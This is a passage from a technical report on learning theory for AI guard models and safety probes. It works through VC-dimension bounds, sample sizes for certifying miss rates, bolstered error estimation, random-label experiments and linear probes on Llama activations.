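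Most guard models are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their distinctive component is attention, which lets each position in a text collect information from other positions according to a score for each pair. Standard attention, called softmax attention, uses exponentials to turn the scores into proportions. Hard attention, a simplification common in theoretical work, takes information only from the position with the highest score.

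The region-counting argument applies to hard attention because finding the highest score requires only the signs of differences between scores. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, used this to show that a hard-attention transformer with an input of T tokens has a VC dimension of at most order LW log(TW). The number of score comparisons grows as T³, but the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so going from 8,192 tokens to about a million raises LW log(TW) by only 15% for an eight-billion-weight model.

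They also constructed transformers whose VC dimension is at least of order LW log(TW/L), which nearly matches the upper bound. In their construction, the input contains a table of every string of B binary digits, and the weights store the address of the row that holds the desired labels. The table takes up about 2^B positions, so a single look-up in an input of length T supplies about log T labels.

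The theorem does not cover some features of real guard models, such as layer normalization, a rescaling step that most language models use. Many models also use gated units, which multiply the output of one unit by that of another. For a ReLU version of these units, the bound grows by a further factor of L.

*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends Karpinski and Macintyre's method to multi-layer transformers with softmax attention, layer normalization and real-valued weights. For any fixed architecture, the VC dimension is at most of order n⁴, where n is the input length. Attention computes an exponential for each of the n² pairs of positions, and Khovanskii's bound depends on the square of the number of exponentials, which gives the fourth power. The paper's lower bound is only of order n, and it relies on adjusting the numbers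 that mark each position while all other weights stay fixed.

The constant in front of n⁴ is very large and depends on the architecture. The proof counts exponentials once per layer, per attention head (a layer usually runs several attention computations in parallel) and per weight. For eight billion weights, 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 8,192 tokens, the square of that count is about 3 × 10⁴¹. The true VC dimension may be far smaller, but nobody has proved a bound for softmax transformers close to the one for hard attention.

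In *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) proved a general result that covers all of these cases. An o-minimal structure is a collection of mathematical operations in which every definable set of points on the number line consists of finitely many points and intervals. Addition, multiplication, division, exponentials and ReLUs all belong to one such structure. If all the operations in a fixed architecture belong to a single o-minimal structure, the network has finite VC dimension, however large its weights. The theorem gives no values for the constants, which depend on the architecture. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite VC dimension doesn't help anyone choose between standard architectures, since nearly all of them have it.

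### Where the VC dimension is infinite

The sine function breaks the o-minimal condition because it equals zero at infinitely many separate points. Huang and Li note that the first section's rule, which labels x harmful when sin(ax) is positive, has infinite VC dimension even when x must be a whole number. The rule can shatter the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on if a = 2πc and the binary digits of c are chosen to match the labels, with 0 for harmful and 1 for harmless, followed by an extra 1. This works because doubling x moves the next digit of c into first place, and that digit determines the sign of the sine. For example, c = 0.0101 in binary, or 0.3125, labels 1 harmful, 2 harmless and 4 harmful, because the three sines are 0.92, −0.71 and 1. Any digit of c can determine the label if x is large enough, whereas a ReLU network can extract only a limited number of digits from a weight.

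Limiting the size of the inputs removes this problem. Huang and Li prove uniform convergence for two-layer sine networks that read token counts from texts of fixed length. Transformers often use sines to mark token positions, but those sines don't make the VC dimension infinite because they take fixed positions as input rather than unbounded values multiplied by a learned weight.

An activation function can also hide a sine. Pestov (2010), in *A note on sample complexity of learning binary output neural networks*, analyses a network that Sontag built in 1992, whose activation is

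φ(x) = (1/π) arctan x + cos x / (α(1 + x²)) + 1/2.

With α = 100, the cosine term never exceeds 0.01, and the graph looks like an ordinary sigmoid. But the network adds φ(wx) and φ(−wx) and subtracts 1, which cancels everything except the cosine terms. The label then depends only on the sign of cos(wx), so varying the single weight w is enough to shatter sets of any size. Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem covers the standard sigmoid, which has no cosine term.

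Nearest-neighbour rules have infinite VC dimension for a simpler reason. They store labelled examples and give each new item the label of the closest one, so they can reproduce any labelling of any set of distinct items. A filter that compares prompts with an ever-growing list of known attacks works this way, and its training-set error is zero by construction. The family of ReLU networks of all sizes also has infinite VC dimension, since a large enough network can fit any finite set. The finite values above apply only once the developer limits the network's size.

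Unlimited input length has the same effect on some transformers. Yang and colleagues' lower bound grows with the logarithm of the input length T even when the number of weights is fixed, so it is unbounded if T is. Deployed models, however, have a maximum input length. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict runs the same network once per token, and Kratsios and colleagues' result covers such loops only up to a fixed number of steps. Yang and colleagues show that when the training data include complete reasoning traces, the required sample size grows with the logarithm of the combined length of prompt and reasoning. They don't determine how it grows when the data contain only the final verdicts.

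Strictly speaking, even these families have finite VC dimension on text of bounded length, because no family can shatter more prompts than exist. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰⁹⁶⁰ possible prompts of 8,192 tokens, and this is the VC dimension of nearest-neighbour rules with unlimited storage.

### A guard model with eight billion weights

The calculation below applies Yang and colleagues' bound to a guard model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. It treats the model's attention as hard, sets the bound's unknown constant to 1 and uses base-2 logarithms.

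- LW = 32 × 8 × 10⁹ = 2.56 × 10¹¹
- TW = 8,192 × 8 × 10⁹ = 6.55 × 10¹³, and its logarithm is 45.9
- V = 2.56 × 10¹¹ × 45.9 = 1.17 × 10¹³
- n = 12,800 × [ln 160 + V ln(n + 1)], which gives n = 6.5 × 10¹⁸, since ln(n + 1) is then 43.3

The developer would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ harmful examples to show that the miss rate is within 5 percentage points of its training-set value. The requirement is this high partly because the inequality uses (n + 1)^V, a loose bound on the number of labellings. For n above V, the tighter bound (en/V)^V also holds, and using it reduces the requirement to 2.0 × 10¹⁸.

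Accounting for the finite precision of stored weights gives a much larger reduction. The calculated V amounts to about 1,470 binary labels per weight, but models commonly store each weight in 16 bits. At that precision, the guard model has 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits and at most 2^(1.28 × 10¹¹) possible versions, so its VC dimension cannot exceed 1.28 × 10¹¹, whatever its activation functions. For example, a 16-bit weight inside a sine can encode at most 16 labels.

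For a finite family there is no need for VC dimension at all. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one fixed classifier's true miss rate exceeds its rate on n random harmful items by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Adding up these chances over all versions of the model and setting the total to 5% gives

n = [1.28 × 10¹¹ × ln 2 + ln 20] / (2t²) = 8.87 × 10¹⁰ / 0.005 = 1.8 × 10¹³.

This count doesn't depend on hard attention, an unknown constant or a maximum input length. It also allows for rounding, which Dooley and colleagues' theorem excludes. It requires only that the same weights always give the same label for the same prompt.

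If the trained model misses none of its harmful training items, the number of items needed falls again, to 1.7 × 10¹². A classifier with a true miss rate above 5% catches all of n independent harmful items with a probability below 0.95^n, and a similar sum over all versions gives this figure.

| Bound for the guard model | Harmful examples for a gap of 5 points |
|---|---|
| VC inequality, real-valued weights | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
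| The same with the sharper count of labellings | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 16-bit weights | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 16-bit weights, no misses in training | 1.7 × 10¹² |
| 1-bit weights, no misses in training | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |

At the earlier rate of one harmful item in 2,000 messages, collecting 1.8 × 10¹³ harmful items would take more than four million messages from every person alive. With fewer than 44 billion harmful examples, the allowance for 16-bit weights is over 100 percentage points. If the developer compressed the model to one bit per weight, which would probably damage it, they would still need over 100 billion harmful examples.

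These figures do not imply that the training-set miss rate is badly wrong. Each bound has to hold for the worst classifier in the family under the worst distribution of harmful items, and a trained guard model may be far from that case. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that uniform-convergence bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly. Even if a developer's training-set estimate were accurate, the developer could not tell that from the bound.

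### When consistency needs finite VC dimension

Finite VC dimension is both sufficient and necessary to guarantee that training-set error converges to true error at a known rate under every distribution. To see why it is necessary, suppose a family of classifiers can shatter sets of any size, and a developer has n harmful training items. The family then shatters some set of 20n prompts. If harmful traffic consists of these prompts in equal shares, the training set contains at most one in twenty of them. Some classifier in the family flags exactly those prompts and passes the rest, so its training-set miss rate is 0% and its true miss rate is at least 95%. Since this works for every n, no sample size is large enough for all distributions.

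The same argument gives a minimum sample size when V is finite. If harmful traffic consists of V equally common shattered prompts, n random draws leave a fraction of about e^(−n/V) unseen, which falls to 5% only when n reaches 3V. For the real-valued guard model, where V is 1.17 × 10¹³, that is 3.5 × 10¹³ harmful examples. A distribution-free guarantee for that family would need at least this many, however much the constants in the inequality were improved.

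The argument for infinite VC dimension, however, uses a distribution that changes with n. Consistency under a single distribution is a weaker requirement and can hold without finite VC dimension. For example, if a training procedure ignores its data and always returns the same classifier, its training-set error is consistent by the law of large numbers, however rich the family it nominally chooses from. Ghane and Braga-Neto accordingly present finite VC dimension as a sufficient condition.

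Text is a less trivial example. There are only countably many possible prompts (they could all be put in a numbered list), so any distribution over them puts all its probability on individual prompts. Pestov uses a theorem by Michel Talagrand to show that under any such distribution, which he calls purely atomic, training frequencies converge to true probabilities for every family of classifiers at once. He notes that this can also be proved directly.

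Such a proof can start from a finite list of prompts that together make up 99% of harmful traffic. In a large enough sample, the frequency of each prompt on the list is close to its probability, and about 1% of the sample lies outside the list. So for any classifier, the sample frequency of the prompts it passes differs from their true probability by at most slightly more than one percentage point. A list covering 99.9% of the traffic, with a large enough sample, lowers this limit to slightly more than 0.1 points, and longer lists lower it further.

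This argument does not depend on the classifier's architecture, so the training-set miss rate is consistent for every text classifier, including nearest-neighbour rules and sine networks, as long as the training items are independent draws from the traffic the classifier will face. A bolstered estimate is also consistent if its smoothing vanishes as the sample grows. The result still holds when prompts are converted into numerical representations, because countably many prompts have countably many representations.

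But the argument gives no useful rate, because it requires a sample large enough to contain nearly everything that people will ever send. If there were a billion equally likely harmful prompts and a classifier flagged only the ones in its training set, then after a million training items its training-set miss rate would be 0% and its true miss rate would be 99.9%. The true miss rate would not fall to 5% until the developer had collected about three billion items.

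Convergence can be much slower than that. Suppose a family can shatter every finite subset of some infinite set, as Sontag's network with its single weight can. For any rate of growth, Pestov constructs a purely atomic distribution under which the sample needed to learn a good classifier from that family grows at least that fast as the required accuracy improves. The rate can be faster than exponential, or one that no computer program could calculate. The result also applies to training-set error, because a developer who could trust that error for the whole family could learn by minimising it. If the input distribution has any continuous part, training frequencies for Sontag's network never converge uniformly.

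A learner can also find a good classifier even when training-set estimates are unreliable. Pestov gives the example of a family that contains every finite set of points between 0 and 1 and every set that leaves out only finitely many of them. Under a continuous distribution this family is easy to learn, because each set has probability 0 or 1 and the learner in effect has only two options. Yet for any training sample, the family includes the set of exactly those points, which has a training frequency of 100% and a true probability of zero.

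Because text inputs are countable, consistency holds for text classifiers even if their VC dimension is infinite. But this argument gives no convergence rate that holds for an unknown distribution, so it cannot certify the miss rate.

### Networks that grow with their data

Kratsios and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to one fixed architecture and gives no bound that holds uniformly as models grow. The consistency theorems have the same limitation, because they keep the family of classifiers fixed while n goes to infinity, whereas a developer who obtains more data and computing power will often train a larger model.

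The count for 16-bit weights shows how the two kinds of growth interact. Leaving out the negligible term for the confidence level, the allowance is

t = √(5.5 W / n).

The value of t depends only on the number of harmful examples per weight, and reducing it to 5 percentage points takes about 2,200 harmful examples per weight. If a developer doubles both the number of weights and the number of harmful examples, t doesn't change. If the number of weights grows faster than the number of harmful examples, t increases, even though the training-set estimate is consistent for each fixed architecture. A guard model with 8 billion weights and a million harmful training examples has 8,000 weights per example, which makes t about 21,000 percentage points.

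## Experiments that compare the estimates with a known error rate

An allowance of 21,000 percentage points covers the worst classifier a developer could have trained and the worst possible data. Simulations show how far training-set estimates are from the true error in more ordinary cases. Researchers generate training sets from a distribution they chose, or draw small training sets from a large labelled collection. They then measure each trained classifier's true error on thousands of further items and compare it with the estimate.

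### Four classification rules on synthetic data

Ghane and Braga-Neto drew items from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one per class. Each item had ten features, of which six carried information about the class and four were pure noise. On training sets of 20 to 100 items they trained four kinds of classifier:

- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between the classes
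- an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries
- a decision tree that stops splitting at five items per branch
- a 3-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each item the majority label of the three closest training items

The experiment used 200 independent training sets per sample size for each classifier, and used the trained classifier's error on a test set of 5,000 items as its true error. If the true error is around 20%, this measurement has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

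Two of the competing methods retrain the classifier. Ten-fold cross-validation trains it ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the data for testing. The bootstrap trains it on random resamples of the data and tests it on the items that each resample omits.

Plain training-set error was far too low on the small training sets. Bolstering removed much of that shortfall for both SVMs and the tree, and worked best for the linear SVM and the tree, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces. Cross-validation and the bootstrap gave estimates that were too high on average, because they test classifiers trained on less data than the final one. Cross-validation estimates also varied a lot from one small training set to the next, and bolstered estimates varied less than those from cross-validation or the bootstrap. Bolstering therefore had a lower root-mean-square error than cross-validation,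 the bootstrap and plain training-set error for three of the four rules. For those three, the estimator that smooths features and labels together was the best overall.

These conditions suit bolstering, because both the kernels and the data were Gaussian and ten features are few enough for the nearest-neighbour width to work reasonably well. The study measured overall error, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for the miss rate on a rare class.

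Bolstering was slower than cross-validation for every rule and sample size. With the linear SVM and 100 training items, bolstering took 41 milliseconds, cross-validation 18 and the bootstrap 295. For the 3-nearest-neighbour rule, the times were 344, 13 and 658 milliseconds. Bolstering avoids retraining, but this saves time only when training is slow, as it is for a guard model.

Ghane and Braga-Neto use Markov's inequality to relate root-mean-square (RMS) error to consistency. By the same inequality, the chance that an estimate is off by at least τ is at most (RMS/τ)². With an RMS of 5 percentage points, the true error would be within about 22 points of the estimate with 95% confidence. But a developer would need the RMS for their own data distribution and training method. Ghane and Braga-Neto could measure it because they could generate as much labelled data as they liked. A developer with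 thousands of fresh harmful items could use them to measure the miss rate directly.

Bolstering also did well on ensembles. Vu and Braga-Neto trained 51 classifiers on different resamples of the same data and combined their votes. On synthetic data and on gene and protein measurements from patients with breast, lung and prostate cancer, the bolstered estimators generally had the lowest root-mean-square error. They also tested the out-of-bag estimate, in which each item is classified only by the classifiers that weren't trained on it. Each resample omits about 37% of the items, so there are usually plenty of these classifiers for every item. With a corrected count, the out-of-bag estimate was slightly too high on average. This method uses every item for training and still tests on unseen data, but the developer of a guard model would have to train many copies of the model.

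### Why nearest neighbours were the exception

Bolstering left much of the optimistic bias in the 3-nearest-neighbour rule's error estimate. Ghane and Braga-Neto point out that this rule has infinite VC dimension, so their consistency theorem for Gaussian kernels does not apply to it. With continuous features, the bias of the rule's plain training-set error can persist however large the training set is.

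Suppose that in every region of feature space, 20% of items carry the minority label. In a very large training set, an item's nearest neighbours are practically in the same place, and their labels are independent of its own. A training item counts as one of its own three neighbours, so the rule mislabels it only if both of the others disagree with it. This happens with probability

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 16%.

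A new item doesn't vote on its own label, and the vote of its three neighbours is wrong 26% of the time. The training-set error stays ten percentage points below that rate however much data the developer collects.

Infinite VC dimension does not explain the pattern across the four rules, however. Bolstering worked for the linear SVM, the SVM with a Gaussian kernel and decision trees, but only the linear SVM belongs to a fixed family with finite VC dimension. The Gaussian-kernel SVM, and decision trees that grow with their training data, can produce any labelling of any finite set of distinct items. Semi-bolstering corrected the bias for the 3-nearest-neighbour rule much more effectively than ordinary bolstering and gave it the lowest root-mean-square error. It differs only in counting every missed training item as a full error, so the trouble probably lay in how ordinary bolstering discounts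 those items.

### How the right width changes with the number of features

Sima and colleagues found that the best kernel width depends on the number of features. We can calculate how strong this dependence is in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

Let harmful items scatter around a centre at distance m from the origin, with standard deviation 1 in each of d features. Harmless items scatter in the same way around the opposite point across the origin. The classifier flips the signs of the harmless training items, averages all N training items and separates the classes with a flat boundary through the origin, perpendicular to that average. By symmetry, the miss rate equals the overall error.

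The average has a squared length of about m² + d/N, and the d/N part is noise. Because the training items determined the direction, they lie on average √(m² + d/N) away from the boundary on the correct side. New items lie on average only m²/√(m² + d/N) away. A kernel of width σ increases the spread of the training items from 1 to √(1 + σ²), so the bolstered estimate matches the true error when

√(1 + σ²) = 1 + d/(Nm²).

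The table uses m = 2 and N = 100, with 50 items in each class. The nearest-neighbour widths are approximate.

| Features | True miss rate | Training-set miss rate | Width from the nearest-neighbour rule | Bolstered miss rate | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.85 | 6% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 1.2 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.01% | 1.35 | 1.3% | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 35% | 0% | 1.4 | 0% | 26 |

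With 10 features, the training-set miss rate needs almost no correction, but bolstering more than doubles it. With 1,000 features, the rule's kernels are far too narrow, and the bolstered estimate is about a tenth of the true miss rate. The rule happens to be right at some number of features in between, but a developer can't know whether a given problem is close to that number.

The width needed also depends on m. With 1,000 features, moving the centres from a distance of 2 to 1 raises the width needed from 3.4 to about 11. So the stability across data models that Sima and colleagues report does not hold in this example. Someone who knew m could choose the right width, but they could also calculate the true miss rate without bolstering.

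*A Naive-Bayes approach to Bolstered error estimation in high-dimensional spaces* (Jiang and Braga-Neto, 2014) gave each feature its own kernel width instead of using one width for all. For a linear SVM, this did better than the spherical kernel, cross-validation and plain training-set error. It would not help in the 1,000-feature example, because fifty values of a single feature lie so close together that the widths are about 0.1, so the estimate is practically the training-set miss rate.

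### A small network on handwritten digits

The neural network in Ghane and Braga-Neto's study was LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s with about 60,000 weights. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. To make the task harder, they used training sets of only 200, 400, 600 or 800 images, with 200 sets of each size, and measured the true error on the remaining images.

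With 800 images, the previous section's bound for 16-bit weights gives an allowance of about 2,000 percentage points, so it places no useful limit on this network's error rate. The consistency theorem doesn't apply either, because it covers only two classes and the experiment uses ten digits. Any success in this experiment is therefore evidence about typical behaviour that the theory did not provide.

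Bolstering here meant testing the classifier on noisy copies of each image, using the per-pixel noise widths described earlier. It reduced the optimistic bias of the training-set error and had the lowest root-mean-square error of the four estimators in the first comparison, though plain training-set error varied less. Some bias remained, probably in part because the noise was weak in many places, since a pixel that is black in every training image of a digit gets a width of zero.

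The posterior-probability estimate, which compares the network's label for each image with the labels of nearby training images, was too high. Ghane and Braga-Neto used 11 neighbours, counting the image itself. With 200 training images there are only about 20 of each digit, so some of the 11 nearest are likely to show a different digit even when the network is right. If a network labels its whole training set correctly, the estimate equals the share of neighbours whose label differs from the image's, so two such networks get the same estimate even if one has a much higher true error.

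The estimator that smooths features and labels together was also too high. In the digit experiment it was higher on average than the bolstered estimate, which should be impossible under the formula in the preprint. The formula multiplies two numbers for each training image: the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong, and the estimated probability that the image's true label differs from the network's output. The second number can't exceed one, so the combined estimate can't be higher than the bolstered one, which uses only the first. The software presumably computed something else, perhaps by comparing the network's label for each noisy copy with the labels of nearby images. The combined estimator's good results on synthetic data may therefore also come from a formula other than the printed one.

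To remove the remaining bias, Ghane and Braga-Neto multiplied all the kernel widths by a constant κ and used held-out images to choose it:

1. Train the network on a random 80% of the available training images and test it on the other 20%, to get a rough estimate of the bias.
2. Start at κ = 1 and raise it in steps of 0.1.
3. Stop when the estimated bias has failed to shrink for two steps in a row.

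They ran this with one split and with the average of five splits. Both versions had higher variance than uncalibrated bolstering, but they brought the bias close to zero and gave a much lower root-mean-square error. Ghane and Braga-Neto call the results "excellent" in the abstract of the published version.

The calibrated estimate is not purely a training-set estimate, because its level comes from labelled images that the network in step 1 did not see. With 200 training images, that network trains on 160 and is tested on the other 40. If its true error is 15%, the error measured on 40 images has a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, and the calibration passes some of this noise on to κ. Ghane and Braga-Neto's comparisons for the digits do not include the error on the held-out 20% samples as a separate estimate. That estimate would have had some pessimistic bias, since the network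 trained on less data, but it needs no kernels. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much bolstering improved on the held-out error rates used to calibrate it.

Each run also held out 10% of its images and stopped training when the loss on them had not improved for ten passes through the data. Early stopping limits overfitting, so it probably reduces the bias that bolstering has to correct. A developer with too few harmful examples for a test set would have to give up both uses of held-out data, and the experiment doesn't show how well bolstering works without them.

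### Training on meaningless labels

All these experiments used labels that the classifier could learn to predict. If the labels are random, no classifier can predict them for new items, so the true error is at chance level.

Jiang and Simon, in *A comparison of bootstrap methods and an adjusted bootstrap approach*, ran a small version of this test with simulated gene-expression data. They generated samples of 20 patients, 10 from each of two groups, and trained classifiers to tell the groups apart. In one case no gene differed between the groups, so the true error was 50%. In another, 2% of the genes differed. The training-set error of a simple linear classifier and of a 1-nearest-neighbour rule was close to zero.

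The .632 bootstrap, a popular correction, also fails on the meaningless data. It estimates the error as 0.368 times the training-set error plus 0.632 times the error on items left out of the resamples. With a training-set error of zero and an error of 50% on the omitted items, the estimate is 31.6%. A later version, .632+, gives the omitted items more weight when it detects overfitting, but Jiang and Simon found that its estimates tend to be too high when features greatly outnumber samples.

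Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues ran the best-known version with large networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with random ones. An image-recognition network with about 1.6 million weights still reached zero training error, but its error on new images was about 90%, the rate expected from guessing. With the correct labels, the same network also reached zero training error, and its error on new images was about 14%. When they randomised only some of the labels, the true error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Zero training error can therefore accompany almost any true error up to chance level, even when the architecture, the images and the training method stay the same.

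Zhang and colleagues did not test bolstering, but a simple memorising classifier shows what it could report. Suppose half of the items carry the label "harmful" at random, and the classifier copies the label of the nearest training item. Its true miss rate is 50%. Let D again be the average distance from a harmful item to its nearest harmful neighbour. Because the labels are random, the nearest harmless neighbour is typically about as far away. A noisy copy of the harmful item counts as a miss if it lands closer to that neighbour, which means moving more than D/2 towards it. The nearest-neighbour rule sets the kernel width to D/α_d, so the probability is Φ(−α_d/2), which comes to

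- 37% with one feature
- 6% with ten features
- about 3 in ten million with 100 features
- practically zero with the 3,072 numbers that make up a CIFAR-10 image

In high dimension, other harmless neighbours also add a negligible amount to the total. The bolstered miss rate is almost zero when the true miss rate is 50%, and semi-bolstering again makes no difference.

A neural network may place its boundaries much closer to the training items than halfway. Some noisy copies would then cross the boundaries, and the estimate would rise above zero. How far it would rise depends on the shape of the boundary and the kernel width, and there is no reason to expect it to equal 50%.

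The calibration procedure can fail here as well. Testing on 20% of the data would give an error near 50%. But if all the noisy copies keep their labels at κ = 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the estimated bias does not shrink for two steps in a row, and the search stops with the estimate still at zero. A developer would notice the problem only by looking at the held-out error.

The posterior-probability estimate does react to random labels, because it uses the labels of neighbouring items. With three neighbours, including the item itself, each of the other two has a different label from the item half the time, so the estimated miss rate is 33%. With more neighbours, the estimate approaches 50%. It is therefore a useful warning sign for meaningless labels, but it can't distinguish between two networks that both fit their training data perfectly.

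### Tests on larger models

The 2026 journal version of *Generalized Resubstitution for Regression Error Estimation* contains the newest experiments with these estimators. In its experiments on polynomial regression, which fits a curve with a limited number of coefficients, the estimators had lower bias and better variance than the usual sum of squares. In 2025 and 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of bolstering, or of a similar error estimate based on noisy inputs, on a large neural network or a text classifier.

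A developer with a large labelled collection of harmful prompts could run such an experiment by training a guard model on a small part of the collection, computing the bolstered miss rate from noisy internal representations or paraphrases, and comparing it with the miss rate on the remaining prompts. They would have to repeat this for many training sets and several kinds of harm, because a single close match could be luck. For a fair comparison, they would also have to fix the kernel width or the paraphrasing method before looking at the held-out results.

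## Linear probes and final layers of safety classifiers

The VC bounds for guard models were useless mainly because training can adjust billions of weights. A linear probe, which has only a few thousand weights, is a linear classifier trained on a larger model's activations, the numbers that model computes on the way to its output. The larger model's weights stay unchanged. Developers use probes in production because the larger model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation. Probes are also the most favourable case for a training-set certificate, because their VC dimension is modest and exactly known, and their bolstered miss rate has a formula.

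### The VC dimension of a probe

A probe multiplies each of d activations by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and flags the item if the total is positive. Like any linear classifier on d features, it has VC dimension d + 1. It can shatter a set made up of one item whose activations are all zero and d items that each have a single activation of 1, in a different position for each item, and zeros elsewhere. The sign of b decides the label of the all-zero item. Each other item's score is b plus one weight that no other item uses, so the probe can give it either label. The probe cannot shatter any set of d + 2 items, because by Radon's theorem every such set can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, like the crossing diagonals of a quadrilateral, and no flat boundary can separate those groups.

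Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a probe on one layer has V = 4,097. This is small compared with the values for whole networks, but large compared with many collections of harmful prompts. A probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 typical items, harmful and harmless together, and half of all possible labellings of 8,194. A probe trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts can therefore probably reach a training-set miss rate of zero, even if the labels are meaningless.

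For a gap of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality requires

n = 12,800 × [ln 160 + 4,097 × ln(n + 1)].

At the solution, ln(n + 1) is 20.81, the bracket is about 85,270, and n is about 1.09 billion harmful examples.

Newer inequalities ask for less. Portier (2026), in *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes*, considers a family that can label 2n items in at most S ways. The probability that any classifier's true miss rate m exceeds its training-set miss rate by more than t√(m/n) is at most

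1.5 × S × e^(−t²/4).

Since m cannot exceed 1, a gap of 5 points requires at most n = 1,600 × (ln 30 + ln S) harmful examples, or about 127 million with the simple count S = (2n + 1)^V. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the better exponent, which Martin Anthony and John Shawe-Taylor had already obtained in 1993. Portier lowers their factor of 4 to 1.5, which reduces n by only about 1,600.

The inequality also gives a tighter limit when the probe misses few harmful training items, because the allowed gap shrinks with the true miss rate. Portier proves a separate, stronger bound for classifiers with no training misses. A developer can always meet that condition by lowering the threshold far enough. The bound still applies, since the family includes every value of b, but the false alarm rate rises.

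| Bound for a probe on 4,096 activations | Harmful examples for a gap of 5 points |
|---|---|
| VC inequality | 1.09 billion |
| VC inequality, sharper count of labellings | 683 million |
| Portier, simple count | 127 million |
| Portier, sharper count | 75 million |
| 16-bit weights | 9.1 million |
| Portier, sharper count, 1% training misses | 3.3 million |
| 16-bit weights, no training misses | 886,000 |
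| Portier, sharper count, no training misses | 828,000 |

The 16-bit rows use the count of possible weight settings from the section on VC dimension, with 4,097 weights instead of eight billion. If one message in 2,000 is harmful, even the lowest figure in the table corresponds to about 1.7 billion messages. Better mathematics could reduce that figure, but any guarantee that holds for every distribution needs at least about 3V, or 12,300, harmful examples.

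Using fewer activations helps much more. If a developer fixes 50 activations in advance, a 16-bit probe with no training misses needs about 11,100 harmful examples to certify a miss rate of at most 5%. If the developer instead uses the training labels to pick the best 50 of the 4,096, the count of possible probes has to include every choice of 50, which raises the requirement to about 16,300. A large developer could plausibly collect that many examples of a common harm, so training data alone can certify a small enough probe. The certificate would not limit false alarms, which could be common because a 50-activation probe might need a very low threshold to catch every harmful training example.

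### When the larger model has already seen the examples

These counts treat the activations as fixed features, which is valid only if the larger model was final before anyone drew the harmful examples. If a developer also tunes the larger model on the same examples, the final layer still has 4,097 weights, but training could have produced many different sets of activations, and the family must include the classifiers built on each of them. In the extreme case, tuning moves the activations of all harmful training items to one side of a boundary and those of all harmless ones to the other, so the final layer separates them perfectly regardless of how the items were labeled.

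Even light tuning greatly increases the number of harmful examples required. Kezins and colleagues tuned their Llama-3.1-8B classifier with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. They added rank-16 matrices to all the linear modules, for a total of about 42 million trainable weights. At 16 bits per weight, with no training misses, the requirement rises from 886,000 harmful examples to about 9 billion.

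If the harmful prompts come from a public benchmark, the larger model's original training text may have included them. Its activations would then depend on the prompts too, and the probe count would no longer be justified. The effect may be small, particularly if the text didn't include the labels, but the theorem can't be used to measure it.

Choosing which layer to read matters much less. Trying all 32 layers and keeping the best one multiplies the number of possible classifiers by 32, which adds fewer than 100 examples to the number required for a 16-bit probe with no training misses.

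### A formula for the bolstered miss rate

A bolstered estimate requires random sampling for most neural networks, but not for a linear classifier, because a weighted sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian.

Let w be the list of weights, xᵢ the activations of harmful training item i, and K the covariance matrix of the kernel around it. A random point from the kernel has a score with mean w·xᵢ + b and variance wᵀKw. The classifier labels the point harmless if this score is negative, so the item contributes

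cᵢ = Φ( −(w·xᵢ + b) / √(wᵀKw) ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The bolstered miss rate is the average of these contributions. If the kernel has the same width σ in every direction, the formula simplifies to

cᵢ = Φ(−rᵢ/σ),

where rᵢ = (w·xᵢ + b)/|w| is the item's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier misses it.

With two activations, weights (3, 4), b = −5 and σ = 2, the weight vector has length 5, so each distance is the score divided by 5.

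| Activations of harmful item | Score | Distance from boundary | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 20 | 4.0 | 2.3% |
| (2, 2) | 9 | 1.8 | 18.4% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.4 | 42.1% |
| (1, 0) | −2 | −0.4 | 57.9% |

The training-set miss rate is 25% and the bolstered miss rate is 30.2%. Ghane and Braga-Neto print the formula without the minus sign, which gives the share that the classifier gets right (69.8%). A lemma in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) confirms that the minus sign is needed. It gives a linear classifier's error on one Gaussian cloud as an upper tail probability of the normal distribution, which shrinks as the cloud moves further onto the correct side.

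The formula depends on the activations only through the scores, so bolstering in 4,096 dimensions is the same as blurring a list of scores with a one-dimensional kernel of width √(wᵀKw). As shown earlier, the nearest-neighbour rule usually makes that width far too small in high dimensions. A developer could choose a wider kernel for the scores directly, but the right width depends on how much training has raised the scores of the training items above those of new ones, which the developer can't determine from the training scores alone.

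Adding noise to the weights gives a similar formula. *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (2018) uses a classifier with no constant b and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each weight. A harmful item then contributes Φ(−w·xᵢ/|xᵢ|), where the length of the item's activation vector replaces the kernel's spread. The average of these contributions is the training-error term in a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error of a randomly perturbed classifier without using VC dimension.

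### One Gaussian for a whole class

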